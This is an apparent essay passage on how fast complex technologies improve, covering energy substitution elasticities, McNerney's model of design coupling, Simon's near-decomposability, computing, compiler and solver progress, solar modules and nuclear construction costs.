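Economists have measured substitution most thoroughly for energy, because the oil shocks of the 1970s and later climate policy made them want to know how people respond to its price. *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016) combined nearly 2,000 estimates from 416 papers. On average, a 10 per cent rise in the price of energy reduces its use by 2.2 per cent in the short run and 6.5 per cent in the long run.

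These figures, −0.22 and −0.65, are price elasticities of demand, not estimates of σ. A price elasticity is close in size to σ when the input accounts for a small share of costs and total output stays the same. As a rough illustration, suppose that energy accounts for 5 per cent of costs and never improves while everything else improves without limit. The ceiling on the overall gain is about 47-fold with σ at 0.22 and about 5,200-fold with σ at 0.65. Energy and other inputs are complements in both cases, but the short-run ceiling is more than a hundred times lower.

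The difference arises mainly because a company that wants to save fuel can choose a more efficient machine when it next buys one, but can do little with the machines it has. Economists call this "putty-clay", because the design is soft before the purchase and hard afterwards. *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand* (Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2019) shows that if firms can change their technology only in the long run, demand must respond less in the short run. In the paper's model, demand moves towards its long-run level at a rate that depends on how quickly capital wears out. If the remaining gap closed by 7 per cent a year, half the adjustment would take about ten years.

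Energy use varies little with price from year to year but a lot between countries with different prices, as one would expect if substitution is slow. However, this pattern does not prove that substitution is slow. *Models of Energy Use* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 1997) compares a putty-clay model with an older one in which energy and capital are strong complements even in the long run, and both reproduce the pattern.

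*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) estimates σ from American data since 1949. It finds that σ between fossil fuel and the combination of capital and labour is near zero in the short run. When the price of fuel jumps, businesses keep using nearly the same amount, so their spending on it rises almost in proportion. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey, 2017) also finds that σ = 1, the usual assumption in climate economics, cannot explain important patterns in the American data.

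Over longer periods, inventors can reduce how much of a scarce input the economy needs. Hassler and colleagues find that energy-saving technology hardly advanced for decades before the oil shocks, then improved rapidly. In their model, the share of income spent on fossil fuel would eventually approach 100 per cent if nobody directed research towards saving energy, as the formula for complements implies. With such research, they estimate that the share settles at around 7 per cent and consumption keeps growing by about 1.9 per cent a year. In the long run, the economy behaves much as it would at σ = 1, with stable shares, even though σ is close to zero at any given moment.

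Moving researchers to energy saving takes them away from other work. In the same data, progress in saving capital and labour slowed when progress in saving energy sped up. The long-run figure therefore includes the effect of moving effort towards the slow input, as well as the effect of switching to existing alternatives.

### Estimates at extreme ratios

Economists can measure σ only over the range of prices and quantities that have occurred, but the formula applies it to any range. At σ = 1, the table's 501-fold gain requires the system's use of the fast tasks, relative to the slow one, to rise 1,000-fold. No estimate from energy markets covers a change of that size, and Hassler and colleagues say that their figure for how readily research can shift between inputs holds "given our range of past data".

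A hypothetical case shows how wrong the extrapolation can be. Suppose that σ in the table's system is exactly 1 until each unit of output uses a fifth as much of the slow task as it did originally, after which no further saving is possible. Until the other tasks have become about six times as productive, every measurement will give σ = 1 and suggest no ceiling. When they are 1,000 times as productive, the gain is 47 instead of the 501 it would be if σ had stayed at 1, and it can never exceed 50.

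Some evidence suggests that savings get harder to find. Labandeira and colleagues find that long-run responses to energy prices have been weaker since the 1973 oil shock, and suggest that people had by then used up many of the ways to save. But a weaker response after one shock is far from proof of a fixed minimum, and other things also changed after 1973.

Past estimates of σ can also be too low. Someone who measured how easily American mills could replace sperm oil in 1850 would have found few good alternatives, because chemists had not yet invented the lubricants that later replaced it. New alternatives can appear when prices reach ratios nobody has seen before, partly because nobody had reason to look for them earlier. The record of energy and whale oil therefore gives no firm value of σ for a system whose modules have diverged a thousandfold.

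The speed of the improvement matters too. The whale-oil and energy figures come from economies where people had decades to redesign machines and wear out the old ones. If most of a system improves a thousandfold in two years, but replacing the equipment around the slow module takes twenty, the short-run value of σ applies for most of those twenty years. Better tools might shorten that period, but only if they speed up the design, manufacture and installation of the replacements.

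## Do more modules, or more links between them, slow improvement?

The bottleneck argument's fourth premise and Hanson's point about coupling both suggest that complexity slows improvement. In 2011 MIT News reported on research with the same conclusion, that more complex technologies improve more slowly. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives this result from a mathematical model in which "complexity" means the links between modules. The number of modules matters much less.

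### A model of trial and error

In the model, a technology consists of n modules, each with a cost, and the cost of the whole is the sum. (Running time would do as well as cost, or anything else that adds up across modules.) Changing one module can affect others, as when a new engine needs a different gearbox. Innovation then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a module at random.
2. Find all the modules whose costs depend on it, including the module itself. There are d of them.
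3. Give each of these d modules a new cost, drawn at random.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep all the changes. Otherwise discard them all.

The number d measures coupling. It equals 1 when a change to a module affects nothing else.

The simplest case is a single module whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, a new draw is lower with probability c, and a lower draw lands on average at c/2. The average attempt therefore reduces the cost by c × c/2:

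dc/dt = −c²/2

The solution of this equation falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts so far. An exact calculation gives an average cost of 1/(t + 1), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. Each success still removes half the remaining cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

Some modules are harder to improve than this, so the model makes the chance of drawing a cost below c proportional to c^γ when c is small. A higher γ means good ideas for a single module are scarcer. At γ = 1, halving the module's cost halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and at γ = 2 it cuts that chance to a quarter.

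Coupling has a similar effect, because several new costs have to be low at the same time. Suppose that γ is 1 and every module's cost is already down to a tenth of its maximum. A single draw beats a single module 10 per cent of the time. Three draws add up to less than the current total of three modules only 0.45 per cent of the time, and ten draws beat ten modules about once in 3.6 million attempts. Each further halving of the costs divides the chance of success by 2^(γd). In the long run this gives

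cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

| Coupling (d), with γ = 1 | Cumulative attempts needed to halve the cost | Cumulative attempts needed to cut it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 3 | 8 times as many | a billion times as many |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 10³⁰ times as many |

Manufacturing costs often fall by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. If production roughly tracks the number of attempts, this corresponds to a γd of about 3.

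The number of modules, n, does not appear in the exponent. It affects only the slow start before the long-run pattern sets in, which lengthens in proportion to n. If two designs have the same coupling and the same initial cost, the one with 30 modules needs three times as many attempts as the one with 10 to reach any given cost, because each module gets a third as many attempts. Halving the cost again then multiplies the attempts by the same factor for both. This agrees with the earlier result that n equally difficult modules need n times the effort. An extra link is worse, because it raises the factor for every halving. At γ = 1, going from d = 3 to d = 4 raises it from 8 to 16.

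### When some modules have more links than others

In real designs, modules differ in how many others they affect. The module that affects the most others isn't always the bottleneck, because a module can also improve when designers change something else.

Suppose that redesigning module A disturbs four modules, A included. If that is the only way to improve A, each attempt has to get four costs right at once. But if redesigning module B disturbs only A and B, designers can improve A through B and have to get only two costs right. McNerney and colleagues therefore look for the easiest route to each module, meaning the smallest d among all the changes that affect it. The module whose easiest route is hardest sets the long-run pace. They call the d of that route d*, and it replaces d in the formula:

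d* = the largest, over all modules, of the smallest d through which designers can improve that module

To see how progress looks from year to year, they simulated some seven-module designs, 50,000 times each. In one design, four modules tied for the hardest route, with d = 2. Costs fell fairly smoothly because luck with one module offset delays with the others. In another, one module's easiest route had d = 4 and no other module's exceeded 2. That module came to account for most of the cost, and the total stayed flat for long periods, with an occasional steep drop.

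The drops are steep because a successful attempt moves much of the stubborn module's cost to modules that are easier to improve. Suppose γ is 1 and the stubborn module accounts for nearly all the cost of its group of four. After a successful attempt, each of the four modules costs about a fifth of the old total, on average. The other three soon lose their new costs, so the group ends up at little more than a fifth of its original cost. A long plateau in a technology's record therefore does not prove that a bottleneck is permanent, nor does a sudden drop show that the long-run pace has changed.

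The model picks modules at random, which wastes attempts on modules that hardly matter any more. A designer who concentrated on the bottleneck would make at most n times as many useful attempts, and the exponent would stay the same. To improve the exponent, designers have to find an easier way to improve the bottleneck. Koen Frenken, an economist whom MIT News asked for comment, drew a similar conclusion about research budgets. He thought part of them should go towards simplifying existing technologies so that people can learn to improve them faster.

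### What steady progress requires

A power law in the number of attempts can still produce exponential progress over time. If cumulative attempts double every year, the cost halves every γd years, so coupling between modules slows the exponential decline but doesn't end it. At γ = 1, the cost halves every year for independent modules (d = 1), every three years at d = 3, and every ten years at d = 10.

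The condition is hard to meet, however, because cumulative attempts can keep doubling every year only if the number made *each year* doubles too. If a fixed team instead makes the same number of attempts every year and γd is 3, then once the slow start is over, a cost that halves between year 1 and year 8 halves again by year 64 and then not until year 512. Attempts can grow faster than the research staff, because computers can also generate and test designs.

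The technology may itself be used to make the attempts, and may speed them up as it improves. Suppose halving the cost doubles the attempts per year. Maxwell's condition about tiers of difficulty then applies, with each halving as a tier. At γd = 1, progress is exponential. At γd = 3, each halving needs eight times as many attempts as the last, so it takes four times as long. Progress accelerates only if γd is below 1, which is hard to achieve with coupled modules, since even d = 2 requires a γ below one half.

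All this assumes, pessimistically, that every attempt starts from scratch. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on knowledge of science and of past designs. They also say that modeling attempts as changes to the current design could alter the predictions. The effect could be large. If each new cost were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the current one, the chance of success would be one half, however low costs had become and however many modules the change affected. Costs would then fall roughly exponentially with the number of attempts. Real designers presumably fall somewhere between starting from scratch and this case, and the power law between cost and production suggests that improvements become harder to find.

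The historical evidence is mixed on how much improvement depends on effort. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review records showing that individual technologies tend to improve exponentially over decades, each at its own rate. They point out that a power law in cumulative production gives the same pattern if production also grows exponentially. But they cite earlier work by Magee and others in which exponential improvement continued even where the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, did not grow exponentially. They also cite a study of military products in the Second World War, which attributed about half the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a trend independent of it.

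One explanation for the trend is that a field can borrow ideas from elsewhere. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tests a theory in which usable ideas grow exponentially across all of science and technology, and each field absorbs them at a rate proportional to 1/d. A field could keep improving exponentially even if its own research effort is flat, as long as the supply of ideas from outside keeps growing.

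### Keeping changes from spreading

Decades before this model, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon studied how a system's structure can keep a disturbance in one part from spreading to the rest. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two fictional watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is assembling.

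If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, Tempus has to add a part about 2.3 million times on average to finish a watch, and Hora about 1,170 times. Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long (4,000 by Simon's rougher calculation). The parable is about assembling a system. Simon's example of a safe comes closer to improving one. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who can test only complete combinations has to try 50 billion billion of them on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 trials are enough. The safe still has ten dials, but in the model's terms the clicks reduce d from 10 to 1.

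Few real systems separate so completely. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly but the subsystems interact only weakly. He gives the example of a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, regardless of the temperature in other rooms. The rooms take days to reach a similar temperature, and during that time each room responds only to the average temperature of the others. Someone working on one such subsystem can therefore ignore the details of the rest for a while, but not indefinitely.

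Simon also suggests that such systems are common in nature, though rare among all conceivable ones, because they are the complex systems that have had time to evolve. If he is right, minds and economies are probably less strongly interconnected than a random collection of interacting parts would be. Simon describes the economy this way, with the price of a commodity depending mainly on a few other commodities and some broad averages, although consumer spending links almost everything.

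Engineers can create near-decomposability on purpose. Baldwin and Clark (2000) argue that the computer industry grew so fast because it built complex products from subsystems that different teams could design independently. The teams could try whatever they liked as long as they followed design rules that fix how the subsystems fit together. A disk drive maker can change everything inside the drive as long as the drive still works with the standard connector. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes "hidden" modules, whose design decisions don't affect anything outside them, from "visible" modules, which contain the design rules.

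Working out design rules before anyone has built the modules takes a lot of work. The rules also become hard to change, because a new connector affects every module that uses the old one. In McNerney's model, d* would equal n if an interface contributed to the cost, affected all n modules and could be improved only by changing it directly. The modules would improve quickly for a long time, until the interface accounted for most of the remaining cost. After that, the system would improve mainly through rare, difficult redesigns of the whole. How much this matters depends on how much of the cost is due to the interface, which may be very little for a good one.

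Designers can also put the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2003) simulated designs made up of 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five modules with a few links between them. The designers did not know this structure and could divide the work among any number of teams. Each team repeatedly tried changing one decision and kept the change if its own part got better, even if another part got worse. Designs could score from 0 to 1, and random designs scored about 0.5.

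After 100 rounds, five teams with the correct boundaries had reached 0.680 and a single team in charge of everything had reached 0.663. Thirty teams with one decision each were still fluctuating between 0.565 and 0.575, because they kept undoing each other's work. After 1,000 rounds the single team had reached 0.685, slightly above the level where the five teams had settled. Too few divisions therefore mainly delayed improvement, whereas too many prevented most of it. Three or six teams did about as well as five, so small errors in the number of divisions did little harm. The result depends partly on how designers search. When firms improved only by copying whole modules from one another, coarse divisions did more harm than fine ones.

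Intel's Itanium processor, which Ethiraj and Levinthal describe from a newspaper account, is an example of this. As many as 500 engineers worked on the chip in separate groups, each responsible for one piece. When the groups first put the pieces together, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Engineers later made small changes to speed up the slowest signals, but many of these changes disrupted the timing elsewhere, so one change could create new work for several hundred people.

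Physics also limits how far designers can separate modules. Basnet and Magee summarise an argument by the engineer Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that combine mechanical, electrical and optical parts. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can arrange the circuits to hardly affect each other. Machines that handle a lot of power need closely matched parts, and the power produces heat, vibration and other side effects that spread to other parts. To save weight and space, designers also make one part do several jobs, which adds links. The Itanium's troubles suggest that chips lose some of their advantage when designers push them to the limits of size and speed.

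### Does coupling predict how fast technologies improve?

McNerney and colleagues proposed calculating d* from diagrams of which parts affect which in various technologies, then checking whether the technologies with a higher d* improved more slowly. But nobody has an independent measure of γ, so anyone running this test has to assume that differences in γ average out. The value of d* also depends on how detailed the diagram is. Treating a car's fuel system as one module gives a different value from showing every pipe and valve. And when Basnet and Magee looked for suitable diagrams, they found only one for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew.

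Instead, they took about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted six words or word stems that inventors often use when one part of a design causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". The technologies' performance had improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. They assumed that the frequency of these words is proportional to d. The theory then predicts that the rate of improvement rises with the reciprocal of that frequency, and it did, with a correlation of 0.56. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time. In 20 random selections of 14 of the technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

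A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in rates, and the rest comes from other causes and measurement error. Basnet and Magee expected something like this, because their theory includes another factor, how performance changes with the size of a design. Their result is more credible because they chose the words by reading patents rather than by looking for the ones that best predicted the rates.

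This measure is indirect, though. Inventors may write more about failures and disadvantages because their field has improved slowly, in which case the word count would partly measure the outcome it is supposed to explain. Inventors used the words most often for aircraft, as one would expect, but MRI scanners were among the technologies for which they used them least. Yet Basnet and Magee mention MRI machines, along with aircraft and jet engines, as products so complex that charting their interactions is laborious. Either MRI scanners have many parts but fairly few troublesome links, which would be a good example of the difference between the number of parts and the coupling between them, or the word count misses links that a diagram would show.

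The centrality of a technology's patents in the citation network predicts improvement better. Singh and colleagues use a measure of how often the patents lie on a path that leads from earlier inventions to later ones. Across 30 technologies, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, and the researchers who developed the measure chose it as the most accurate of several they tried, which tends to overstate its accuracy. Still, one explanation they offer is that central technologies gain more from advances elsewhere. That would weaken the bottleneck argument's second premise, that an improvement to one module does not carry over to others, since some discoveries evidently help many technologies at once.

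### The cost of complexity in evolution

Biologists have had a similar debate. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point. A mutation moves the organism a step in a random direction. With more traits there are more ways to move in a wrong direction, so a step of a given length is less likely to help. A step a fifth as long as the distance to the best point brings the organism closer about 38 per cent of the time with 10 traits, 16 per cent with 100, and less than 0.1 per cent with 1,000.

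In 2000 the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr calculated that the speed of adaptation in Fisher's model falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. He called this the cost of complexity. Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait, so adding a trait always adds links too. The model therefore cannot separate the effect of having more traits from the effect of having more links.

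Geneticists have since found, in yeast, worms and mice, that most genes noticeably affect only a small share of the traits measured, though experiments miss small effects and so underestimate how many traits a gene influences. If a typical mutation affects five traits, it matters much less whether the organism has 100 traits or 10,000. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) argues that organisms built this way gain fitness much faster than others, and that this explains why all many-celled organisms seem to share the property. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to arrive at this arrangement, whereas engineers usually have to guess where to divide a system before they know how its parts will interact.

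## Which complex technologies have improved quickly, and which have not?

Maxwell's post treats computer chips as an outlier. Since the 1960s, chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Maxwell suspected that they could do this because making transistors smaller and faster doesn't require improving dozens of different parts. Maxwell adds that the whole computer usually has other bottlenecks.

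Chip manufacturing has improved quickly despite having many bottlenecks. To print finer patterns on silicon, a factory needs better light sources, lenses, light-sensitive coatings, etching, wiring, insulation and inspection. Designers need software that can lay out billions of transistors, and the finished chip needs a package that carries signals and removes heat. In the late 1990s, manufacturers began replacing aluminium wiring with copper because thinner aluminium wires slowed the signals. In 2007, Intel changed the insulating material inside its transistors because the old layer had become a few atoms thick and leaked current. Lithography, the printing step, was harder to improve. The industry had hoped to switch to extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but large-scale production with it began only around 2019. Until then, manufacturers kept using the older light and printed finer patterns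 by putting water between the lens and the silicon and by printing one layer in several passes.

From the early 1990s to 2016, the industry published roadmaps to coordinate work on all these parts. The roadmaps listed what lithography, wiring, packaging and testing would have to achieve each year, and marked in red any requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers could therefore start on a bottleneck years before it held up production. In Rosenberg's historical cases, people usually noticed the lagging part only once it was already holding up progress. Chip companies also had to keep raising their research spending to sustain the pace of improvement.

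For decades, each time transistors shrank, designers could fit more of them on a chip, and each one was faster and used less power. Designers could use these transistors almost anywhere on the chip. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, reports that microprocessors improved by about 40 per cent a year for over 40 years, or roughly a millionfold, and lists the sources of those gains.

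| Source of the gain | Change | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate (steps per second) | 3 MHz to 4 GHz | 1,300 |
| Processors (cores) per chip | 1 to 32 | 32 |
| Instructions handled at once | one per 4–10 steps, to 4 or more per step | 10–20 |
| Size of the numbers handled in one step | 8 bits to 64 bits | 4 |

Multiplied together, these factors give 1.7 to 3.4 million, which is more than the total because few programs can use all of them fully. On a logarithmic scale, the clock rate accounts for about half. The four kinds of improvement needed different engineering, but all used smaller transistors. Chip makers had to improve many different parts to make each shrink possible, and the shrink then improved nearly every circuit on the chip.

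### What whole computers could do

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measures how much computation users got for their money, a broader measure than transistor counts, which describe only one part of a computer. It uses the price and speed of more than 200 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Compared with calculating by hand, the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

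Nearly all of this improvement came after the mid-1940s. The cost of computing fell by about 31 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47 per cent a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 per cent.) The median computer of the 1960s was about 1,700 times as fast as the median computer of the 1940s, although integrated circuits reached commercial computers only in the mid-1960s. Rapid progress therefore began before Moore's law, with vacuum tubes and then separately packaged transistors.

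From 1982 to 2001, whole computers improved faster than their chips, exceeding the rate implied by Moore's law by 18 percentage points a year. If other parts had been holding computers back, whole machines should have improved more slowly than their chips. Between the 1980s and the early 2000s, the median machine's clock rate rose about 220-fold, its fast memory 8,000-fold and its overall performance 5,600-fold.

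Errors could build up in an index that spans so many kinds of machine, so Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The larger weakness is that the series leaves out software, networks, and input and output equipment. It therefore shows that the parts needed for calculation improved together, but doesn't cover everything a user waits for.

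### After clock rates stopped rising

Processor clock rates stalled in the mid-2000s, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes this mainly to the power that higher rates require. Until then, transistors had used proportionately less power as they shrank, a relationship called Dennard scaling, so chips could run faster without overheating. When this relationship broke down, designers put more cores on each chip instead of raising clock rates.

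That made Amdahl's law relevant to ordinary computers. A program that is 1 per cent sequential can run at most 39 times as fast on 64 cores as on one. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once. Hennessy estimated that a 64-core chip limited to 180 watts could keep only 46 cores running.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued Nordhaus's work for processors up to 2022. On average over four benchmarks, the cost of computation fell by about 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent from 2005 to 2015, and 3 per cent from 2015 to 2022. One benchmark, on which the cost rose after 2015, pulls the last figure down. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost fell nearly a thousandfold when measured by how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, but only a little more than tenfold when measured by how long it takes to complete a single task. This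 difference shows the effect of relying on more cores.

Progress was faster for work that is easy to split into parts that run at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and the cost of computing on them still fell by about 17 per cent a year after 2015.

Parts of the same machine have also improved at different rates. *Cloudspecs*, by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis, compares the computers Amazon rented out between 2015 and 2025. It summarises the old trend as processor performance per dollar doubling every two years, which would have meant a 32-fold gain over the decade.

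| What a dollar buys | Gain, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Network bandwidth | about 10 times |
| General processor benchmark | about 3 times |
| Databases held in memory | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times |
| Speed of solid-state storage | none since 2016 |

Over roughly the same period, the core count of Amazon's largest computation-focused machine rose from 18 to 192. Amazon's profit margins don't seem to explain the slow gains per dollar, because Steinert and colleagues found a similar trend in the list prices of AMD's server processors. They suspect the databases gained less than the processor benchmark because they depend heavily on how quickly data arrives from memory.

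### The gap between arithmetic and memory

Memory has improved more slowly than processors for decades, much as Wulf and McKee expected. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak arithmetic speed of leading hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while main memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. Those are annual increases of about 73, 26 and 19 per cent. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

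Chip designers made use of faster arithmetic by using each piece of data more times after fetching it from memory. Without this reuse, most of the extra speed would have been wasted waiting for data. Hennessy describes how a number fetched once in Google's first chip for neural networks could be used in up to 256 multiplications. Reuse also saves energy, because fetching a number from main memory takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying it.

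Some computing jobs can reuse little of the data they read from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Serving many users together lets them share each reading, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that memory still limits this work more than arithmetic does.

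Manufacturers have eased the bottleneck by stacking memory chips next to the processor. A stack delivered 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and delivers 2,048 in the 2026 generation. But each stack is hard to make, and Ma and Patterson report that the price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while for ordinary memory it fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. The capacity of memory chips is also getting harder to raise. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will have taken more than ten. Memory is still improving, but it remains well behind the processor's arithmetic speed.

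### Why solvers gained more than compilers

Maxwell's post also cites compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions for a processor. Todd Proebsting had proposed, half in jest, that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) tested this by running standard programs on one workstation with the compiler's optimizations switched on and then off. With the optimizations on, programs that mostly handle whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs ran 8.1 times as fast.

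Maxwell's post counts these gains from about 1970. Scott spreads them over 45 years of research from 1955, which gives annual gains of 2.8 and 4.9 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for hardware. The test probably understates the total somewhat, because even with its improvements switched off, the compiler used techniques that the earliest compilers lacked.

Later evidence suggests that the pace has slowed. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) describes even Proebsting's 4 per cent a year as too generous. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared versions of one compiler released ten years apart. The newer version made most code run 10 to 20 per cent faster but took about twice as long to compile it. The test covered only one library, which was already well tuned, and the post warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.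 *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found a similar trade-off in gcc, another widely used compiler. After nine years of development, gcc took 42 per cent longer to compile code but produced faster programs.

Scientific and mathematical software has sometimes improved far faster. Mixed-integer solvers look for the best plan when some choices must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that on a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period. The exact figure depends on the time limit set for each solver run, and this case was chosen for the paper because it was the fastest algorithmic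 progress identified in a related field.

Maxwell suggested that compilers improve slowly because they must handle a huge variety of programs, but the solvers' benchmark is varied too, so variety can't be the whole explanation. A bigger difference is that solver developers can change the method itself, while a compiler has to carry out the method the programmer chose. Any given method has a fastest possible version on a given machine, and once the compiler's output is within a factor of two of that speed, the compiler can never double it again. In a solver's problem, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the problem's size, so a better way of ruling out bad plans early can save almost all of the work.

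Solvers also combine different kinds of parts. One part simplifies the problem, another tightens its constraints, and others guess good plans or decide which choice to explore next. Improvements to these parts tend to multiply, because each one leaves the other parts less to search. A solver fits Maxwell's description of a heterogeneous system, but its parts aren't separate steps that each take a fixed share of the time.

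Databases fall between the two. Maxwell attributes their progress largely to Moore's law. *A Measure of Transaction Processing 20 Years Later* (2005) finds that from 1985 to 2005 the number of simple bank transactions and the amount of sorting a dollar could buy both rose faster than Moore's law, thanks to software, parallel machines and cheap mass-produced parts as well as better chips. For sorting, the gain was about 68 per cent a year, against 58 per cent for Moore's law. Over 20 years these rates compound to about 32,000-fold and 9,400-fold, so Maxwell was right that most of the gain came from hardware. Speed per processor hardly rose in the last ten of those years, probably because of memory bandwidth.

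Large gains from software can also come from correcting years of neglect. Hennessy gives the example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), where a carefully tuned program ran 63,000 times as fast as a simple one in Python on the same 18-core machine. Rewriting the program in a faster language made it about 50 times as fast. Using all the cores multiplied the speed by a further 7, arranging the data to suit the memory by 20, and using instructions that handle several numbers at once by 9. A programmer can make these gains only once. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, the source of the example, says future gains from software, algorithms and chip design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Progress in algorithms has already been uneven. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) cites a study in which nearly half of them had never improved, while 14 per cent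 had improved faster than Moore's law.

### Solar modules

A solar module, the panel that turns sunlight into electricity, got cheaper through many changes at once. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, explain a fall of about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. Their model of the cost has roughly this form:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs, per square metre) / (watts per square metre × share of output that is usable)

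The costs in the numerator add up, like the times in Amdahl's law, while the quantities in the denominator multiply, like Kremer's factors. Doubling the watts from each square metre therefore halves the cost per watt, whatever makes up the cost.

Higher efficiency was the largest single cause of the 97 per cent fall in the cost of solar modules, accounting for almost 25 per cent of it. The rest came from cheaper silicon, thinner and larger wafers, cheaper glass and other materials, less waste, and bigger factories. No one of these improvements could have produced the whole fall, and manufacturers pursued them in parallel for three decades. Kavlak and colleagues found that research and development was the most important driver of these improvements over the whole period, but that economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001.

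Solar module prices have kept falling. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules for roughly 10 US cents a watt, down from more than 50 cents in 2012. Some of the latest fall reflects a glut rather than lower costs, and many manufacturers sold at a loss.

No single trend like the shrinking transistor produced most of the gain in solar modules, so they are better evidence than chips that a heterogeneous system can improve a great deal. They improved more slowly, though. A 97 per cent fall over 32 years is about 10 per cent a year, less than a third of the rate Nordhaus found for computing between 1945 and 1980. The module is also only one part of a solar installation. On American houses, most of the price now goes on labour, permits, sales and other equipment, none of which has fallen in price nearly as fast.

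### Nuclear plants and buildings

Nuclear power plants in the United States became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that later plants of a standard design typically cost more than the first. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware.

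Regulation explains part of this. Safety rules required thicker structures and more checking, and rule changes during construction could force builders to redo finished work. But Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the concrete shell around the reactor, to safety rules. They also found that workers on recent projects got as little as one-thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected, and they stress that plant designs coped poorly with conditions that vary by site and over time.

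Coupling probably made the other problems worse, since changing one pipe or wall in a nuclear plant can require new calculations and approvals for nearby parts. Nobody has measured how much coupling contributed. Neither coupling nor the physics of reactors seems to be the main cause of rising costs, because costs did not rise everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) found much milder increases in several countries and a decline in South Korea, which built a few standard designs repeatedly. These figures leave out interest, which is a large expense when construction takes a decade.

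Technologies built on site can improve too. Coal-fired power plants, like nuclear ones, are large and assembled on site, but their costs have fallen, and McNerney and colleagues plot the decline alongside those of solar cells and transistors. But a nuclear industry gets few chances to learn. A country may start one or two reactors a year, each taking many years to build, while solar factories make hundreds of millions of nearly identical modules. In the model of trial and error, progress can be slow because there are few attempts as well as because each one is difficult.

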